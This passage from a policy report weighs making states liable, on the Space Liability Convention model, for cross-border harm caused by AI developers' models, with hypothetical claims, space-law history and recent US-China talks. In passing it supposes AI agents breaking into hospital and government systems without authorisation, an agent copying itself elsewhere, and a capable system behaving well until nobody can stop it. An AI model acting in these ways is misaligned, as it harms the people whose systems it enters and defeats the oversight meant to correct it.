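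A very large harm would probably lead to a claim. If an AI agent shut down hospitals across State E for weeks and people died, preparing a claim would cost little compared with the loss, and the public would expect the government to act. Canada's experience suggests that a government will bring a claim against even a superpower when it has spent millions and can document why.

The host state is much less certain to pay. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, a tiny sum for a superpower. A government facing a $50 billion claim would have far more reason to dispute which model was responsible or which losses counted. If the procedure stayed the same, it could also lawfully reject a commission's award.

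One fault in a popular model could also harm many countries at once, whereas Canada was the only claimant in 1979. Suppose ten states each claimed $5 billion. If the host state settled with one for half, the other nine would expect the same, bringing the total to $25 billion. The host state might therefore refuse to settle with anyone until all ten accepted a single agreement. Victims in a country ready to settle early would then have to wait for the slowest government.

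## Whether state liability would change the supervision of AI developers, and whether states would accept it

If states made no claims for small AI harms and paid nothing for very large ones, compensation alone would be a weak reason to make them liable. Supporters could still argue that liability prevents harm by giving governments a reason to supervise developers. Applying that argument to AI is this report's own analysis, but space law provides some evidence about each step.

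### The incentive argument, link by link

The argument is that a government that expects to pay for accidents abroad will want to avoid them, so it will license and inspect the companies that could cause them. Companies that need a licence would then take more care and cause fewer accidents. In the hospital example, State A would expect to have to pay State E, so it would require its developer to test agents for unauthorised break-ins and would stop the release of any model that failed.

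If a government's expected bill is too small to notice, or if its licences are a formality, the treaty prevents nothing.

### Why states passed space licensing laws

Most governments that license space companies did not pass their licensing laws soon after joining the Liability Convention, which suggests that liability was not what drove them to do so.

| Licensing law | Year the state joined the Convention | Purpose stated in the law |
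|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1969 | 1995 | None |
| United States, 1984 | 1973 | Encourage private launches, meet international obligations and protect the public |
| Britain, 1986 | 1973 | Meet international obligations |
| Australia, 1998 | 1975 | Regulate space activities, provide compensation and carry out the space treaties |
| New Zealand, 2017 | 1974 | Develop a space industry, meet international obligations and manage the state's liability |

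The dates of these laws fit the growth of private launches better. In 1982 a Texas company launched the first privately funded American rocket and had to get approval from several agencies, because no single one was in charge. Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act two years later. Australia passed its law when companies were proposing launch sites at Woomera and on Christmas Island, and New Zealand passed its law in the year of Rocket Lab's first test flight.

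Private launches explain the timing of these laws, but not why governments chose licences. A more obvious reason than liability is the duty of "authorization and continuing supervision" in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The two reasons are hard to separate, because the phrase "international obligations" in these laws covers both. Norway passed its law 26 years before it joined the Liability Convention, but this doesn't rule out liability as a reason, because Norway joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1969 and Article VII of that treaty already made launching states liable.

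The effect of liability is clearer in the financial terms of these laws. Sweden's 1982 act makes operators reimburse the state for compensation it has paid under a treaty, and Britain's 1986 act requires a similar indemnity. A treaty that only made states liable for AI harm might therefore produce mostly insurance and reimbursement rules. If its drafters also want inspections, they should include an express duty to supervise.

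Even then, the duty to supervise and the duty to pay could fall on different governments. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes the same complication in space law. In the hospital example, State B might have to pay because the company trained the model there, although only State A could regulate the whole company. State B could refuse to host risky training runs, but it could do little about what the company did afterwards.

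### Did supervision make anyone more careful?

Licensing changes what space companies do. The FAA normally refuses a launch licence if the expected number of public casualties is above 1 in 10,000. After SpaceX's Starship broke up on its first full test flight in April 2023, the agency identified 63 corrective actions for the company.

The Convention probably explains little of this, because most people living near an American launch site are American and cannot claim under it. The United States would have to protect them anyway. After debris had fallen on the Turks and Caicos Islands, the FAA extended the aircraft hazard area for a Starship flight in May 2025 from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles, much of it outside the United States. That helped foreigners, but it also protected Americans flying through the area.

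States that launch their own rockets provide a cleaner test of whether liability changes supervision, because the state that would pay for damage also directs the engineers. Between 2020 and 2022, China launched four Long March 5B rockets whose core stages, each weighing about 20 tonnes, fell back to Earth out of control. Pieces of one landed in Côte d'Ivoire and pieces of another in Borneo, and Spain briefly closed part of its airspace as a third passed over. China was liable for any damage the stages did on the ground abroad, but it kept launching the same design.

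After Cosmos 954, the Soviet Union launched no more radar satellites of that type for over two years, and it redesigned the reactor so that the fuel core could separate and burn up in the atmosphere. Canada's claim may have contributed to the redesign, but the Soviet Union had also been publicly embarrassed, and it made the change before it had paid anything.

Companies respond to close government supervision, but there is little evidence that fear of having to pay foreigners makes governments supervise companies closely.

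### Are the expected payments too small to matter?

The C$3 million that Canada received is the only known payment on a formal claim in the 54 years since the Convention opened for signature. That averages about C$56,000 a year for all launching states together, which would not pay for one inspector.

AI incidents could cost much more than Cosmos 954 did, but a host state would weigh the cost of supervision only against the damages it expected to pay. Suppose a developer in State A has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage abroad. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If victims claim 80% of the time and State A pays half of what they claim, it can expect to pay $80 million a year. An inspectorate that halved the risk would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year but save State A only $40 million. If the inspectorate cost $60 million a year, State A would lose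 money by creating it. If State A always had to pay valid claims in full, the inspectorate would save it $80 million a year, which is more than the inspectorate would cost.

With these invented numbers, the incentive works only if awards are binding. But the Soviet bloc refused binding awards in the negotiations, and most launching states still have not accepted them.

The best reply is that governments respond to more than expected payments. A treaty duty gives a regulator an argument to use inside its own government, and New Zealand's act mentions the state's liability in its list of purposes, although nobody had ever made a claim against the country. This reply is reasonable, but it supports a treaty with clear duties as much as one with large payments.

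### Could a state pay, and should its taxpayers?

The American government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so a $50 billion claim would take about 1% of its annual revenue. The government could not pay a $20 trillion claim, and the most a smaller host state could pay would be much lower.

States have paid large sums for harm before. By 2022 Iraq had paid $52.4 billion for losses from its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, mostly from its oil revenue. But the payments took about three decades, and the UN Security Council had imposed them on a country that had just lost a war. Nobody could impose the same on the United States or China. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, several European governments compensated their own farmers, but none brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union.

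A state can pay only so much, but a developer would run out of money even sooner, so this limit is not a good reason to reject state liability altogether. It does make the rule useful mainly for harms in the millions or billions of dollars.

The taxpayer objection is more political. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, warns that state-backed compensation could make the public bear the losses while companies keep the profits. Tran reports that far fewer scholars support fully state-funded schemes than no-fault compensation, except where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

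A law that lets the state recover its payment from the developer would relieve taxpayers of much of the cost, up to what the developer can afford. Either the host state's taxpayers or the foreign victims must bear the rest. The taxpayers have at least benefited from the developer's taxes and jobs, and they can vote for stricter rules.

Tran's exception may also apply more often than it seems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that treats private developers as part of its national defence cannot easily claim that their accidents are a purely private matter.

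### Would liability make states hide incidents?

A state that must pay for an incident has a reason to keep quiet about it. The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning about Cosmos 954. In 1986 it announced the Chernobyl accident only after instruments at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, but an AI incident may leave nothing for other states to detect.

Under a due diligence standard, officials have a reason not to read worrying safety reports, because reading one may create evidence of what the government knew. Absolute liability removes that reason, because ignorance is no defence. But it gives the state more reason to hide the source of an attack, since the state will owe money as soon as the victim identifies the model.

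The treaty could penalize concealment, for example by adding 50% to the award if the host state knew of an incident and failed to report it. On a $60 million claim, State A would save $60 million if it hid the incident successfully and lose an extra $30 million if the incident was discovered. Hiding it would still save money on average if the chance of discovery was below two in three. The penalty would therefore have to be much larger for incidents that are hard to discover, or the treaty would have to protect employees who report them.

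### Is liability useless against irreversible harm?

Nobody could present a claim after human extinction, and compensation would mean little after the permanent loss of control over an AI system. For the risk that concerns Druzin and colleagues, liability could therefore help only by changing behaviour beforehand.

State liability might change the supervision of AI developers indirectly. A developer that monitors its AI agents to stop them from breaking into hospital computer systems may also notice an agent that tries to copy itself elsewhere. But precautions against ordinary accidents could miss a more capable system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

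*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes charging developers for such risks early, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an accident costs $10 million and shows that the developer had accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage from that risk was $100 million, so a court would add that amount to the award.

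This would strengthen the incentive, but courts would have to estimate a probability on which experts differ by several orders of magnitude. It would also not fit a treaty that copied Article XII, under which compensation is meant only to restore the victim. For irreversible harm, direct rules about which systems companies may build and release are a better tool than liability.

### The bargain in 1972 and in 2026

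In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were the states most likely to owe compensation, but each was also at risk from the other's satellites. The Convention would therefore protect both of them as well as cost them money.

| | 1972 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the activity | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies |
| Most likely payers | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
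| States that could only be victims | Most of the world | Most of the world |
| Likely claims | A few accidents | Many incidents, including deliberate misuse |
| What other states could offer | Return of astronauts and hardware | Customers, data centres and parts of the chip supply chain |

The United States and China are in a similar position today to the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, because each hosts frontier developers and each could suffer from the other's models. Most other states have no frontier developers, just as most had no rockets in 1972. The larger difference is that the expected cost of liability is higher for AI, because satellites rarely hurt anyone, whereas people all over the world use the same few AI models every day.

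Suppose, for illustration, that American models cause $3 billion of damage abroad each year, $200 million of it in China, and Chinese models cause $500 million in the United States. Under a treaty between the two countries alone, the United States would gain a net $300 million a year. Under a worldwide treaty, it would lose a net $2.5 billion. It would therefore have good reason to sign the bilateral treaty and refuse the worldwide one, which State E needs.

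The other states have some bargaining power. In the 1960s they could offer the space powers the prompt return of crews and equipment that came down on their territory. Today the Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the European Union could let developers sell models there only if their host state had joined a liability treaty. If a host state refused, though, European businesses would lose access to some of the best models.

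### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have so far discussed warnings and military control. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said China saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments nevertheless agreed later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

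Interest revived in 2026 after Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the American and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

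On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions compensation.

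Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, these two countries, the most important host states, are unlikely to accept absolute liability to each other soon, let alone to everyone else.

### Supervision by voluntary accord

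The White House accord of 29 September 2026 suggests that a government can start to supervise developers without accepting any liability to foreigners. President Trump signed it with six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

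The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each is also to announce by then a process to stop its models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Australia's Medicare portal. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

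This weakens the claim that liability is necessary for supervision, since months of incidents and public pressure produced a first version of supervision without liability. But the accord is much weaker than a space licence. The companies choose their own auditors, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports no penalties for missing a date. Nothing reported about the accord requires the government to approve a model before release. A future administration could also drop it without breaking any promise to another state, whereas a treaty would give State E a right to object.

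### Published proposals on cross-border AI harm

No published proposal seems to apply the launching-state rule to frontier AI. The closest is a single sentence in Chesterman (2021), *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, which calls the Liability Convention "an interesting model" for damage that crosses borders. Chesterman then turns to a different idea, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also suggests a global rule that every AI system's conduct must remain traceable to a person or organisation present in at least one state. Such a rule would help State E with its hardest problem, even without a right to compensation.

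Manifund's *Making AI Labs Accountable*, an undated application for $28,000 in research funding, proposes to adapt commercial space law to AI developers. It concentrates on private law, such as compulsory insurance and directors' duties, rather than payments between states. The applicant argues that the two fields have the same structure because both lack clear territorial jurisdiction. That is only partly true, because no state owns outer space, while every AI company and data centre is in some state's territory.

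Writing that discusses AI and the Convention together is usually about AI on board spacecraft, as in Wedenig's *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*.

Tran's January 2026 paper is the most detailed comparison of existing schemes that might work for cross-border AI harm. It covers vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage, but not space law. It deliberately recommends no particular institution.

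The nuclear model is the most useful for a treaty on state liability because it combines private and public money. Under the Paris Convention and its supplement, the operator's insurance pays first, covering at least €700 million. The state then pays up to €500 million, and the member states together pay up to another €300 million. This money would run out if the damage exceeded €1.5 billion.

Tran sees several difficulties in copying this for AI. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and poorer countries might be unable to pay their share. Nuclear law also makes one operator liable for all the damage, which works because reactor operators are large. Many businesses that build products on AI models are small, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers already use contracts to shift liability onto them. For frontier models, the treaty could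 avoid this problem by treating the developer as the operator.

According to Tran, private companies in the United States would not build nuclear reactors while they faced unlimited claims, so in 1957 Congress gave them government-backed cover and made them strictly liable. That bargain would be harder to repeat with AI developers, who have attracted enormous investment without such protection and so have less reason to accept strict liability in exchange for it.

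When states have discussed dangerous activities in general, they have tended to put the cost on operators. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on cross-border harm recommend that the operator be liable without fault, and that the state only ensure more money is available if the operator's is insufficient. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which Druzin and colleagues call the first binding international treaty on AI risks, consists of general principles on human rights and democracy. Neither text suggests that states would readily agree to pay before operators do.

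### Four partial versions

States that would refuse an AI treaty copying the whole Liability Convention might accept one that copied part of it. The assessments below are original analysis and use the fuller version of the hospital example, in which State E loses $90 million and could claim up to $60 million under Canada's method if lost income is included.

| Version, adopted alone | Money for State E | Main benefit |
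|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn and answer questions | None | The hospitals can stop the attack sooner |
| Reimbursement of response costs | $20 million | Covers near misses as well as disasters |
| Commission with recommendatory awards | Whatever the host state agrees to pay | An independent public account of the facts |
| Liability capped at $1 billion per incident | $60 million | Full payment for medium-sized harms |

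States seem most likely to accept a duty to warn. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents opened for signature five months after Chernobyl and entered into force a month later. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign. A similar duty for AI would depend on domestic law, because a government cannot report what its companies do not tell it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both the United States and China would need to make companies report to them before the channel between the two countries could work.

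The duty's usefulness would depend on which incidents triggered it. Triolo expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites to be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. The US–China channel does not cover Australia or State E, so other states would need their own agreement. A duty only to warn would give the host state little financial reason to prevent incidents, though it might fear the publicity.

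**Reimbursement of response costs** would avoid most of the argument about what counts as damage. State E would recover its $20 million in incremental costs, but its patients would get nothing under the treaty. Unlike the full Convention, this version would clearly cover an intrusion that forced a government to check its systems but broke nothing. A host state most needs a reason to examine a developer's controls after such a near miss. But the bills would be small, and a government might prefer paying them to supervising its companies.

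**A commission that can only recommend awards** would have little to recommend unless another rule required states to pay. It could still establish the facts. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of naval officers found that the firing was unjustified, and Russia paid about £66,000, although the report was not binding. Britain had also been preparing for war, so the report was not the only pressure on Russia. An AI commission could establish the facts only with access to the developer's logs.

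**Liability capped per incident** would come closest to the Convention. With a $1 billion cap, State E would receive its full $60 million. If ten states suffered $5 billion each from the same fault, they would share $1 billion and recover 2% of their losses. The cap would also weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, as a cap on a company's liability would.

A cap might nevertheless persuade a host state to sign. The United States wanted one in the 1960s, and a finance ministry can budget for a known maximum. The drafters could set a low cap that rises automatically each year unless a majority of parties objects. They could also remove the cap for a host state that failed to supervise its developer or hid the incident, so that the amount a state risked would depend on its own conduct.
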